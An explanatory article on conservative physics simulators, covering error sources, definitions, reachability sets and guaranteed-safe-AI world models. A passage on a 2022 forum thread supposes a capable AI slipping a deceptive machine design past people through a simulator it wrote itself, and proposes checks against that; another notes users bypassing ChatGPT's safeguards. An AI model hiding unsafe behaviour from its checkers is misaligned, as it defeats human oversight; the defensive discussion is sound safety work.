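# Conservative physics simulators: making a simulation err on the side of safety

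## How physics simulators work and where their errors come from

A conservative physics simulator is a computer program that predicts how a physical system will move and is built or run to err on the side of caution. If it predicts that a robot will stop short of a wall, the real robot should stop short of the wall too. It may raise false alarms, but it should not report that something unsafe is safe. Engineers need such programs when they must show that a machine is safe but cannot test it until it fails, as with nuclear reactors and robots whose controllers learn their behaviour in simulation. They can compute every possible outcome instead of just one, build pessimistic assumptions into the calculation, add random disturbances, or rerun the program over a range of uncertain quantities, such as how slippery the floor is, and keep the worst result. All these methods try to allow for the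 errors of an ordinary simulator, so this section explains how one works and where its errors come from.

### One time step of a wheeled robot

A simulator works out where everything will be a few milliseconds from now, and then starts again from there. As a formula, each jump is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), θ, w(k)).

Here k counts the steps, and the state x(k) is the list of numbers that describes the system at step k. For a wheeled robot, these are its position, heading and speed, and how fast each wheel turns. The control input u(k) is the command sent to the motors and brakes. The parameters, such as the robot's mass and the grip of the floor, are written θ (theta). The disturbance w(k) is anything that pushes the system without a command, such as a gust or a pebble under a wheel. Many simulators leave out w, so the same inputs always give the same outcome. Meißenhelter, Weller and Zachmann,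 in *Uncertain Physics for Robot Simulation in a Game Engine*, list this false precision among the differences between simulation and reality.

Simulators usually compute the function f with a physics engine, a software library that many of them share. Common engines include PhysX, MuJoCo, Bullet and ODE.

Suppose the robot rolls towards a wall at 2 metres per second and locks its wheels half a metre away. The engine first adds up the forces on the robot, including gravity and motor torque, and it already simplifies at this step. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that most simulators assume a motor delivers the commanded torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command, whereas real motors lag and have dead zones, and real batteries lose voltage under load.

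The engine then handles contact. It checks which shapes touch or overlap, generally using simplified versions of the shapes to save computing time, and calculates the forces that keep them from passing through one another. Contact also produces the friction that stops the robot. The coefficient of friction, μ (mu), is the largest sideways force two surfaces can exert on each other, divided by the force pressing them together. Textbook values for rubber are about 0.8 on dry asphalt, about 0.5 on wet asphalt and 0.1 or less on ice. A robot skidding from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so our robot needs 25 centimetres at μ = 0.8, 41 centimetres at 0.5 and just over 2 metres at 0.1.

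Once the engine has calculated the forces, it integrates them, turning force into a change of speed and speed into a change of position. Several of the robot benchmarks examined in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) advance by 2 or 4 milliseconds at a time. On a floor with μ = 0.5, one 4-millisecond step slows the robot by about 0.02 metres per second and moves it just under 8 millimetres closer to the wall. The robot comes to rest after about a hundred such steps.

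Finally, the simulator computes what the robot's sensors would register in the new state, such as the distance to the wall, often adding a little random noise. This reading goes to the controller, the program that chooses the robot's actions. A controller may be written by hand or learned from data, and in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, it is called a policy. The chosen action becomes the next control input, and the cycle repeats. A run is one series of these cycles from a starting state to an end time. A safety requirement is an exact condition that a run must meet to count as safe, such as the distance to the wall staying above zero at every step.

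### The reality gap and five kinds of error

The reality gap is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real system does. Aljalbout and colleagues give it a formal shape. For the part that concerns motion they write

G = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ],

where T is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state s and action a, D is some measure of how far two such predictions lie apart, and E is the average over the states and actions that occur in reality. A second term of the same form covers the sensors. They also insist that the gap is a large number of smaller gaps with separate causes, and for the purposes of safety it is useful to sort these causes into five kinds.

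A simulation may start from the wrong state. *LABIT* (2026), a benchmark for robotic assembly, reports that a one-millimetre error in a part's position changes which surfaces touch first, which in turn changes the direction and size of the forces for the rest of the task. Sometimes the starting state is physically impossible. Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of 2000 stored starting states in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated manipulation tasks, had objects sunk into the floor or table by up to 37.7 millimetres. The engine pushed them out at up to 1.83 metres per second. This did little harm because the objects came to rest before the controller acted. The controller succeeded about as often from these states as from the others.

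The most familiar source of error is a wrong parameter. The equations are correct, but the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.5 for a floor whose real coefficient is 0.4. Measuring every value takes effort, and many simulations are built without it. In *LABIT*, for example, the stiffness, damping and friction are nominal values that were not fitted to the real parts. The real values also drift as joints wear and motors warm up.

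Structural error lies in the equations themselves, so no choice of parameter values can fix it. In May 2016 winston, a user of the robot simulator Gazebo, reported in *ball rolls forever how to stop it* (2016) that a ball never stopped rolling after a push, although he had set its friction to 0.5. Ordinary friction resists sliding, and a rolling ball does not slide. Rolling resistance stops a real ball, but a reply explained that the ODE engine had no term for it. Another user had suggested damping the ball's motion in general, but that would also have slowed the ball in mid-air after a kick. Attempts to correct a structural error with a parameter typically have this problem, because a value that fixes one situation makes another worse. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) still lists rolling resistance, along with the deformation of soft materials, among the effects that most engines sacrifice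 for speed.

Numerical error arises when the equations are right but the computer solves them badly. Zhou and colleagues traced an example in PhysX. A learned controller placed a can in a basket and let go, and within a single time step the can shot off at 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it. The cause was a fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection, which treated the small triangles of a thin basket wall as degenerate. The engine therefore reported an overlap of about 2 centimetres between the can and the wall when they were not touching, and removed it in one step of 4 milliseconds, which implies a speed of 5 metres per second. When the researchers lowered the threshold, the controller succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs on five such tasks, against 89 before. How an engine resolves an overlap also matters. In a test with the can at 300 positions in the basket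 and no robot, PhysX with the benchmark's settings threw the can out in 91 per cent of cases. MuJoCo, which separates overlapping bodies more gently, did so in 5 per cent.

Longer time steps cause errors that are harder to notice than a can flying across the room. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns that coarse steps and simplified contact can produce motion that looks plausible but is dynamically wrong.

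The last kind of error comes from real randomness, and would remain even with perfect equations and arithmetic. A floor has patches and debris, so no two crossings are quite alike. Simulators tend to ignore this variation or, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, reduce it to Gaussian noise (independent draws from a bell curve), which misses how real disturbances are correlated in space and time. For example, a wheel that hits a wet spot is likely to still be in the same puddle a moment later.

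The textbook *Physical AI* (2026) points out that feedback amplifies any gap between simulation and reality, so all of these errors grow during a run. The controller responds to a slightly wrong state with a command suited to that state, the command leads to a state that is further off, and the cycle repeats over thousands of steps.

### Ignorance and chance

These five kinds arise from two sorts of uncertainty, which call for different mathematics. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. For example, the friction of a particular warehouse floor may be a definite number that nobody has measured, and an afternoon with a force gauge would narrow it down. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether a gust of wind arrives during a given run. We can measure how often gusts occur and how strong they are, but we still can't predict whether the next run will meet one.

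In the step equation, ignorance mostly concerns θ, the starting state, and the form of f, while chance enters through w(k). Some quantities involve both. On a floor with scattered wet patches, for example, friction depends partly on how wet the building generally is, which is fixed but unknown, and partly on whether the route happens to cross the patches, which is chance.

Confusing the two can hide a danger. Suppose we know only that the floor's μ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. One programmer treats this as chance and has the simulator draw a new value at every step. The robot takes about a hundred steps to stop, so the high and low draws cancel out, and nearly every run ends within 3 centimetres of the 41 that a steady μ of 0.5 would give. The wall is 50 centimetres away, so the robot looks safe. But the real floor has one value, and if that value is 0.3, the robot needs 68 centimetres to stop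 and hits the wall every time. A second programmer, who picks one value for each whole run, finds the collision when trying the low end of the range.

Even the second programmer has to know the range of possible values, and assigning a probability to each value takes more knowledge, which is often missing. Structural error is harder to handle. It comes from ignorance too, but no choice of parameter values would correct it, so there is no obvious range to search.

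### The ball that did not bounce

It can be hard to identify the kind of error in a simulation. In *Testing Physics Engines with Live Robot Programming*, Fabry and Sinclair (2016) used version 7 of Gazebo, a simulator that lets users switch between physics engines. They dropped a simulated ball using the default settings, and it bounced three times with the ODE engine but didn't bounce at all with Bullet. A cylinder on a slope slid down upright in a straight line with ODE, but tipped over and tumbled end over end with Bullet.

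At least one engine had to be wrong in each case, but Fabry and Sinclair declined to say whether the ball's error was structural, meaning a fault in an engine itself, or came from its parameter settings. They proposed a set of small tests of behaviour. The first counts the bounces, the second checks that each is lower than the last, and the third checks that the height falls by the same ratio each time, as it should if every impact removes the same share of the energy. An engine can pass the first two and fail the third. For most situations with contact and friction, though, there is no exact solution to test against, so engines can only be compared with each other or with real physical behaviour.

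The ball test is too old to judge today's Gazebo by. Version 7 belongs to the old line of numbered releases, now called Gazebo Classic, and The Robot Report relayed the developers' announcement that all of these have reached the end of their life. The old line used ODE as its default engine. The rebuilt simulator uses DART by default, and its documentation, Gazebo's *Physics engines*, describes support for Bullet as preliminary. The Gazebo roadmap for the release due in March 2027 adds MuJoCo, partly for its handling of contact. A change of engine does not in itself prove that balls now bounce correctly. An unconfirmed report on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Physics Material Restitution in Newton Physics in 6.0.1*, describes the same symptom in a newer engine, Newton, where a sphere hardly leaves the ground whatever bounciness the user enters, even the maximum.

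### Errors on both sides of the safety line

People set up an ordinary simulator to be accurate, so they enter their best single estimate of each parameter and take the result as the most likely outcome. This is sensible for design work. *LABIT* used nominal values and reproduced the timing and rough magnitude of real contacts well enough to help improve controllers. Best estimates are less suited to a yes-or-no question about safety, because the truth can lie on either side of them.

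For the robot approaching the wall, a simulator with μ = 0.5 predicts a stop 9 centimetres short of it. If the real value is 0.4, the robot needs 51 centimetres to stop and hits the wall. If the simulator instead uses 0.4 and the real value is 0.5, it predicts a collision that would not happen. Both errors are 0.1, but overestimating μ can lead to the release of a robot that crashes, while underestimating it leads at most to an unnecessary redesign.

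Zhou and colleagues measured a very similar effect. They took 59 runs of one learned controller in which the physics engine had thrown an object about, and replayed each with the same recorded actions but with a limit on how fast the engine could push the object out of an overlap. Of the 40 runs that the benchmark had scored as failures, 21 now passed. Of the 19 that it had scored as successes, 10 now failed; in some of the original successes, the can had flown out of the basket and landed back in it. So 31 of the 59 verdicts depended on how the solver handled overlaps, though the controller's overall success rate rose only from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent because most of the changes cancelled out. The replays are themselves simulations, and success here means an object in the right container, which is not a safety requirement.

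Chance alone would produce errors in both directions. A controller that learns inside the simulator can make the balance worse, since it may learn to exploit the errors that favour it. The usual measures of a simulator's quality do not show the direction of its errors. The formula for the reality gap averages a distance, which has no sign, and Aljalbout and colleagues define the corresponding gap in a controller's performance as the absolute difference between its average scores in simulation and in reality. Engineers can measure these gaps and sometimes bound them, but even when both are small, the simulation may still wrongly predict safety in the few cases where the real machine is unsafe.

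## What makes a simulator conservative

Of the two possible errors, missing a real danger and reporting a false one, a conservative simulator can make only the second.

An exact definition has to name two things. One is the safety requirement, S, such as "the robot never touches a wall". The other is the domain of use, D, which is the range of situations in which people may rely on the simulator. A situation consists of a starting state, a controller and the surroundings. D might therefore read: this robot, at up to 10 metres per second, on smooth level floors with a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8, under any controller. A simulator is conservative for S on D if, for every situation d in D,

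the simulator reports that S holds in d ⟹ S holds in every real run that can start from d.

The definition refers to every real run because two runs from the same start can end differently by chance. Equivalently, the simulator reports a violation wherever a real run could break S. The converse need not hold, so the simulator may also report violations that could never occur.

The requirement to cover "any controller" is demanding when the controller comes from machine learning, because training can exploit the simulator's errors. If the simulator's results are correct for 99 controllers out of 100 but it also passes an unsafe one, the training algorithm may well select the unsafe one.

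### Stopping and tipping

The definition specifies the requirement because the same assumption can be cautious for one requirement and unsafe for another. Suppose a robot moves at 10 metres per second over floors whose friction coefficient μ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If it locks its wheels and skids straight ahead, it stops in v²/(2μg), which is 6.4 metres at μ = 0.8 and 25.5 metres at μ = 0.2. A programmer worried about the robot hitting walls will therefore set the friction low.

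Now suppose the robot skids sideways. Friction holds back the wheels at floor level while the mass higher up carries on, so the robot tends to topple over its leading wheels. The toppling moment is μmgH, where m is the robot's mass and H the height of its centre of mass. The robot's weight resists with a moment of mgT/2, where T is the track, the distance between the left and right wheels. The robot tips if the toppling moment is the larger of the two, which happens when

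μ > T/(2H).

With a track of 0.6 metres and a centre of mass 0.6 metres high, the threshold is 0.5. Road-safety engineers use the same ratio for cars and call it the static stability factor. The Transportation Research Board's *Vehicle Dynamics* (2002) puts the friction of good dry pavement at about 0.9, which is high enough for our robot to tip, and explains that vehicles on wet or icy roads tend to slide instead. A programmer worried about tipping will therefore set the friction high.

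| Friction coefficient μ | Stopping distance from 10 m/s | Sideways skid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25.5 m | slides |
| 0.4 | 12.7 m | slides |
| 0.6 | 8.5 m | tips |
| 0.8 | 6.4 m | tips |

A simulator with one fixed μ needs a value of 0.2 or less to be conservative about stopping, whatever the distance to the wall, but a value above 0.5 to be conservative about tipping, so no single value works for both. An engineer could run two simulators, one with low friction and one with high friction, and accept the robot only if it stops in time in the first and stays upright in the second. That works here because two short formulas show that less friction is worse for stopping and more friction is worse for tipping. For a robot arm pressing a part into a slot, engineers may not know in advance whether more or less friction is worse.

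Even with the right choice of friction, a simulator can fail to be conservative if its equations are wrong. Suppose the engineer widens the track to 1 metre, which raises the threshold to 0.83. In a simulator with μ = 0.8, the robot now never tips. But the formula treats the vehicle as a rigid body, and real suspensions and tyres yield, which brings the wheels' support closer to the centre of mass. The Transportation Research Board expects real vehicles to tip at a threshold about 15 per cent lower, with large differences between models. If the robot's wheels and suspension yield as much as a car's, its real threshold is about 0.71, and it can tip on a floor with μ = 0.8. A vehicle that exceeds the static stability factor for long enough will roll over, but staying below it does not guarantee that the vehicle stays upright, so a conservative simulator needs a lower threshold.

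### Containing every real outcome

A simulator can avoid the choice between low and high friction by predicting a set of outcomes instead of one. It would return every stopping distance from 6.4 to 25.5 metres for the original robot, and both sliding and tipping for the sideways skid. The set is an over-approximation if it contains every outcome that can really occur, and possibly others.

This leads to a stronger form of the definition. Let R_real(k) be the set of states that the real system could be in at step k, and R_sim(k) the set that the simulator predicts. The stronger form requires that, for every situation in D and every step k,

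R_real(k) ⊆ R_sim(k).

Every real state is among the predicted ones, so if no predicted state is unsafe, no real state is either.

Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call this property reachset conformance and state that it is both sufficient and necessary for transferring safety results from a model to the real system. It is necessary if the results must transfer for every possible unsafe region. Suppose the real robot can reach a spot outside the predicted set. If a pillar stands there, the simulator will report that the robot is safe, but the robot may hit the pillar.

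If a simulator only has to be conservative for one requirement, its predictions don't have to include the true outcome. With μ fixed at 0.2, it predicts that the robot will stop after 25.5 metres on a floor where it actually needs 6.4. But as long as the formula holds, the simulator never wrongly reports that the robot will stop short of a wall.

Containment at each separate step does not determine which states can follow one another. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) shows this with a simplified model of a pendulum at rest. A single disturbance shifts the pendulum's angle by a to one side or the other, so the angle at the next two steps is either +a both times or −a both times. Listing the possible angles separately for each step gives +a and −a at both steps, which also allows a pendulum that jumps from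 one side to the other.

A faulty simulator that predicts only such jumps would pass the containment test, because its sets are right at every step, but it would predict that the pendulum always changes sides when the real one never does. This error doesn't matter for requirements of the form "never enter this region". For a requirement about a sequence, such as "brake within a second of the warning", engineers need a stricter property called trace conformance, which means that the model can reproduce every real sequence of outputs as a whole.

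Containment has a further advantage when engineers join models together. A brake model that understates the braking force is cautious about stopping distance but may be incautious about skidding, so engineers can't safely use it in a model of a whole car without knowing what the car model will be used to check. A brake model that contains every real braking force can be used in any car model. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove that containment still holds when models are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. For a machine with five components that each come in four versions, engineers can then analyse 20 component models instead of 1,024 complete machines. On a test bench for car brakes, the researchers also built a containing model of a hydraulic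 unit from its measured inputs and outputs alone.

### The simulator that calls everything unsafe

A program that always reports "unsafe" is useless, but it satisfies the definition of conservative without containing any physics, because it can never wrongly report "safe". In terms of sets, it predicts that every outcome is possible, so its prediction always contains the actual outcome.

The same trick works for programs that check other software. A checker is sound if it never misses an error of the kind it looks for. Meyer points out in *Soundness and completeness* that a tool that looks for programs that might run forever is sound if it rejects every program, just as a bank can prevent fraud by refusing every transaction.

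We therefore also need a measure of excess caution. A false alarm is a situation in D that is safe in reality but that the simulator reports as unsafe. Suppose the robot has to stop within 20 metres on any floor with μ between 0.2 and 0.8. According to the formula, it can do this at speeds of up to 8.9 metres per second. A simulator with μ = 0.2 gives exactly this limit. With μ = 0.1, which is lower than on any floor in D, the simulator rejects every speed above 6.3 metres per second. It is still conservative, but it raises a false alarm at every speed between 6.3 and 8.9, and a team that relies on it will build a slower robot than it needs to. With μ = 0.5, the simulator accepts speeds of up to 14 metres per second. It isn't conservative, because it can miss real collisions at speeds between 8.9 and 14.

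Meyer argues that when a method cannot avoid both false alarms and missed errors, it is generally better to accept false alarms. Lützow and Althoff build this ranking into their method by requiring the predicted sets to contain every measurement, then looking for the model with the smallest sets among those that meet this condition.

Judging a cautious simulator requires figures for both the dangers it missed and the false alarms it raised. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly recommends reporting safety together with capability for AI systems that act on learned models of their surroundings. Otherwise, a system can look safe simply by refusing tasks or stopping early.

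### Accuracy, averages and robust controllers

An accurate simulator is not necessarily conservative, because its small errors can still make a situation look safer than it is. A simulator that always overestimates stopping distances by a metre is inaccurate but conservative about hitting walls. Accuracy is still useful. In the method Lützow and colleagues propose for identifying uncertainty sets, engineers surround an ordinary best-estimate model with sets large enough to cover its errors, so a more accurate model can use smaller sets and raise fewer false alarms.

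A simulator can also give a different guarantee by being pessimistic on average. *SPiDR* (2025) presents a method for training controllers in many randomly varied simulators. Each unsafe event has a harm score, and the expected total score has to stay within a limit. The method adds a penalty to the simulated score to make up for the gap between simulation and reality. If the penalty is at least as large as the gap requires, the expected total provably stays within the limit in reality too.

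This safety guarantee applies to the expected cost. If a run with a collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, up to one run in a hundred may end in a collision. By the definition, the penalised simulation is therefore conservative for the requirement "the average cost is at most 0.01" but not for "no run ends in a collision". Bounding the average cost rules out collisions only if the budget is zero. Even the weaker guarantee on average cost can reduce performance, because the controller may avoid rewarding situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

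Conservatism is a property of the simulator, whereas robustness is a property of the controller. A robust controller works in many conditions, such as on floors of different grip, and engineers often train one by varying the simulator's parameters from run to run. Conservatism concerns whether the simulator's test results for a controller can be trusted. Training in a simulator that is wrong about safety can still produce a robust controller, and a fragile controller can correctly fail a test in a conservative simulator. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a controller may carry over to reality both its success at a task and an invalid assumption about safety. The survey calls for researchers to make the reality gap part of the safety argument.

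The assurance can also come from outside the simulator. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a method called Dejavu, which aims to keep every controller in an unlimited series of updates safe with high probability, however inaccurate the simulator. A less accurate simulator only increases the amount of data the method needs from the real system. The method therefore suits machines that can gather real data at an acceptable risk, which rules out, for example, letting a nuclear reactor approach an accident to collect data.

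### From a simulated verdict to a safe machine

Even a perfect verdict from a conservative simulator is only one part of an argument that the real machine will do no harm. The full argument has four premises:

1. The requirement captures the harm. Any run that meets S is harmless.
2. The real system lies in the modelled set. Everything it can do is among the outcomes that the simulator allows for.
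3. The check found the worst case. No outcome in the modelled set breaks S.
4. Use stays within D.

If all four premises are true, the machine does no harm. A conservative simulator needs two of them, containment and a complete search for the worst case. The other two are about which requirement people choose and how they use the machine, and better physics will not make them true.

A requirement can fail to capture the harm because its wording is too lax. In rollover tests, engineers fit vehicles with side supports called outriggers to stop them from tipping all the way over, so they need an earlier sign that a rollover has begun. According to the Transportation Research Board, the strictest engineers count a rollover as soon as one wheel leaves the ground, while others wait until two wheels lift or the outriggers touch the track. Whether a run passes can therefore depend on which sign the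 engineers use.

Optimisation makes the problem worse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on giving AI systems mathematical safety guarantees, cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose S requires the robot's distance sensor never to read less than 10 centimetres. This may be a fair stand-in for not touching walls when the controller is hand-written, but a learned controller may learn to brush along a wall at an angle where the sensor misses it. One remedy is to choose a requirement stricter than safety needs, which again causes false alarms.

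Structural error is the main threat to the claim that the real system lies in the modelled set. For example, no value of μ in the rigid-body formula represents the robot's yielding tyres. Measurements can expose such a failure but cannot rule it out. Lützow and Althoff define the real system's reachable set as the limit of infinitely many measurements, and acknowledge that with a finite number they can check containment for their samples but not prove it in general. The two later papers by Lützow and her co-authors instead give statistical bounds on how often new behaviour will fall outside the sets. These bounds hold only if the new behaviour arises in the same way as the measured behaviour.

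The search for the worst case fails if it misses a dangerous outcome in the modelled set, and testing always carries this risk. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They rank methods of checking on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). By their account, only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much of the set the search has left uncovered after a given time.

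Lützow and Althoff identify a subtler problem, which can arise when an engineer uses one algorithm to fit a model's uncertainty and a tighter one for the safety check. Algorithms that compute outcome sets usually make them somewhat too large. If the engineer enlarges the uncertainty until the looser algorithm's sets contain all the measurements, the tighter algorithm's sets may still leave some measurements out. The safety check must therefore use the same algorithm or a looser one.

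Finally, the machine may leave its domain. Someone might move the robot from the warehouse to an icy yard, or it might slide sideways into a kerb, which can tip a vehicle however low the friction is. The domain can also change around the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without human intervention. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only in the same conditions. Those conditions may change as other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

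The paper proposes monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a simpler backup when there are signs that the model's assumptions no longer hold. The backup is needed because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Monitoring helps only if it detects these signs early enough for the backup to act. Operators can also approve a system for a limited period, after which it moves to a safe state unless someone verifies it again.

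### World models and sound abstraction

The components of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework correspond closely to the four premises. A safety specification states the requirement, a world model predicts the effects of the AI system's actions, and a verifier checks the system against the specification in the world model. The infrastructure for deploying the system includes the monitors and backups. "World model" is a broader term than "physics simulator", and the paper's examples include models of the human body and of the climate.

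Under the paper's definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects that bear on the safety specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate them conservatively. In the formal appendix, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution describes chance, and the set represents uncertainty about which distribution is right. If a gust has a probability of somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent, for example, the set contains a distribution for every value in that range. But the appendix also allows a model that always returns a single precise distribution, and it does not repeat the requirement to over-approximate. Given this and the loose qualifier "if feasible", the paper recommends conservatism but does not make it a strict condition for calling a system guaranteed safe.

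A simulator that returns a set of possible outcomes can include things that nobody can predict in detail. The paper suggests treating human behaviour this way. The model can allow every path a pedestrian could walk, rather than a single predicted one, and the verifier then has to show that the robot is safe for each of them.

The paper also ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect is near the bottom, at level 1. Level 4 models have been formally verified as sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. An abstraction is a coarser description of a system, such as one that records only which square of a grid the robot is in. We can test whether it is sound by comparing two ways of making a coarse prediction from the present detailed state. We can run the detailed physics for a step and then describe the result coarsely,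 or describe the present state coarsely and then run the coarse model for a step. The abstraction is sound if the second method's results include every result the first can produce.

Suppose a corridor is divided into squares one metre long, with square 3 running from the 3-metre mark to the 4-metre mark. A robot starts at 3.7 metres and moves forward at between 1 and 2 metres per second. After half a second it is between 4.2 and 4.7 metres, in square 4. The coarse model records only that the robot started in square 3, so the robot could be anywhere from 3.5 metres to just short of 5. A sound coarse model must therefore return "square 3 or 4". Returning only "square 3" would be unsound, because it would exclude the square the robot is actually in.

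If the test succeeds for every state, the coarse model's predictions contain the true state after any number of steps. However, they can also include states the robot can't reach. After another half-second, the robot is in square 4 or 5, but the coarse model must include squares 3, 4 and 5. If square 3 contains something the robot must not touch, the model raises a false alarm.

Dalrymple and colleagues call the plan to derive world models from basic physics very ambitious and expect it to require an immense amount of computation. They propose that the safety specification require the system to stay where current physical theories are known to be accurate, so that the verifier can check part of the assumption that the model applies. They also concede that perfect physical laws would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can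 deduce from physics alone and that have to come from data.

### A proposal for simulators that return ranges

An informal version of the same idea appeared two years earlier in *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* (2022), an online discussion for unfinished proposals. One commenter suggests asking a highly capable AI system to write a physics simulator that takes a range of possible starting states and produces a range of possible ending states. People would then use it to test machines that the AI had designed, to make it harder for the AI to slip in a design that behaves unexpectedly. A machine whose possible outcomes spread widely would be suspect because its behavior is harder to predict.

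Returning a range is not enough to make a simulator conservative, because the range may be too narrow. This risk matters more than usual here because the AI under suspicion also writes the simulator. The comment recommends testing the simulator against real-world data that the AI has not seen. Another comment in the thread adds that it is better to use several programs built on different principles and compare their results.

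If people use several simulators and accept a machine only when all of them predict it is safe, the combined test is conservative as long as at least one simulator is, even if nobody can tell which. However, the false alarms add up, because any one simulator can block a good design. And if the same AI writes all the simulators, they may share a flaw, in which case adding more does not help.

Withheld data can show that a range is too narrow, but only for kinds of machines that people have already built and measured. For AI-designed nanomachinery, which has no such records, the other comment therefore suggests running the first tests inside a sealed enclosure, so that their safety does not depend on the simulator being right.

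## Simulating every possible outcome at once

The most direct way to make a simulator conservative is to have it compute an over-approximation, tracking a set of states instead of a single one. At each step, it computes a new set containing every state the system could reach from any state in the old one.

### Braking with intervals

The simplest such set is an interval, written [a, b], which holds all the numbers from a to b. Interval arithmetic is the art of calculating with intervals as if they were numbers. To add two of them, we add the lower ends and the upper ends. To subtract, we pair opposite ends:

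[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c],

because the difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second as large as possible. For a product, we multiply the ends in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest results. A careful program also rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so that rounding never pushes a true value out of the interval.

Take the robot that locks its wheels half a metre from a wall. Suppose we know its distance d from the wall to within a centimetre, its speed v to within 0.1 metres per second, and the friction coefficient μ only to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A time step of a tenth of a second keeps the arithmetic short:

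new d = d − 0.1v
new v = v − 0.1μg

The friction term 0.1μg lies in [0.29, 0.69]. The new speed therefore lies in [1.9 − 0.69, 2.1 − 0.29] = [1.21, 1.81], and the new distance in [0.49 − 0.21, 0.51 − 0.19] = [0.28, 0.32]. Two more steps give the rest of this table, with the figures rounded outwards:

| Time | Distance to the wall | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.49 to 0.51 m | 1.90 to 2.10 m/s |
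| 0.1 s | 0.28 to 0.32 m | 1.21 to 1.81 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0.09 to 0.20 m | 0.52 to 1.52 m/s |
| 0.3 s | −0.06 to 0.15 m | 0 to 1.22 m/s |

A negative distance means the robot is inside the wall, so the simulator reports a possible collision. This warning is justified, because a robot that starts 0.49 metres away at 2.1 metres per second, on a floor with μ = 0.3, hits the wall after 0.29 seconds.

The calculation allows the friction to change from step to step, but it follows the lowest value through every step. High and low values therefore can't cancel out, as they can in a simulator that redraws the friction at random.

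The step formula also errs on the cautious side here. It uses the robot's old speed for the whole tenth of a second, which overstates the distance travelled. If a formula could either overstate or understate the result, the program has to calculate a limit on the error and widen the set accordingly.

### Why the sets swell

Intervals work unusually well for braking in a straight line, because the same combination (a short distance, a high speed and a slippery road) is the worst case at every step. In other calculations, the intervals become much wider than the true range of outcomes.

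One cause is the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic treats repeated uses of the same variable as unrelated numbers. If x lies in [1, 2], it computes x − x as [1 − 2, 2 − 1] = [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0. The same error can grow over time. If a damper halves a robot's speed at each step and the programmer writes the new speed as v − 0.5v, the true range of possible speeds halves in width at each step, but the computed range grows by half. After ten steps, an initial uncertainty of 1 metre per second has shrunk to about 0.001 metres per second in reality but grown to about 58 metres per second in the simulator. Writing the formula as 0.5v fixes the problem, but few formulas in a physics engine simplify this easily.

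The other cause is geometric. Keeping a separate interval for each variable encloses the possible states in an upright box, which is seldom their true shape. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it has sides √2 times as long. Turning and enclosing that larger square in the same way makes the sides twice the original length. After eight such steps, the original square is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. Specialists call this the wrapping effect.

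A load swinging from a crane has this motion. If we plot its position against its velocity, suitably scaled, the point travels round a circle once per swing, so 45 degrees is an eighth of a swing. Smaller time steps make the swelling worse because the simulator wraps the set more often. With steps of 10 degrees, the enclosure grows to about 200 times its original width after one swing. As the steps shrink further, this factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535.

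Swelling leaves the simulator conservative but makes it useless once the set reaches the wall whatever the controller does.

### Better shapes, smaller pieces, shorter horizons

Reachability analysis is the general name for computing all the states a system can reach, and much of the work in it goes into finding better shapes than boxes. A popular one is the zonotope, which consists of all the points

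c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₚgₚ, with every β between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre, and the vectors g, called generators, determine how far the set extends and in which directions. An upright square has one horizontal generator and one vertical one. To turn the square, the program turns the centre and both generators. The result is exactly the turned square, so no wrapping is needed. This works for any linear system, meaning one whose next state is a fixed matrix times the present state plus an input. This representation also solves the dependency problem for linear steps. Both v's in v − 0.5v carry the same β, so the subtraction gives exactly 0.5v.

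A disturbance that can take any value within known bounds, such as a gust, adds generators at every step. After a thousand steps there may be thousands of them, so programs merge small generators into a box, which brings back a little of the swelling. Nonlinear systems cause more trouble because they bend the set into a shape that no zonotope matches. The program can replace the curve with a straight line, calculate how far the two can differ over the set, and add that difference as a further uncertainty. A larger set usually means a larger difference, which makes the set swell even more.

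A star set uses the same formula but allows any linear inequalities on the β's, such as β₁ + β₂ ≤ 1, so the program can cut the set along a straight line. This is useful when the system behaves differently on each side of the line, as many artificial neurons do for negative and positive inputs.

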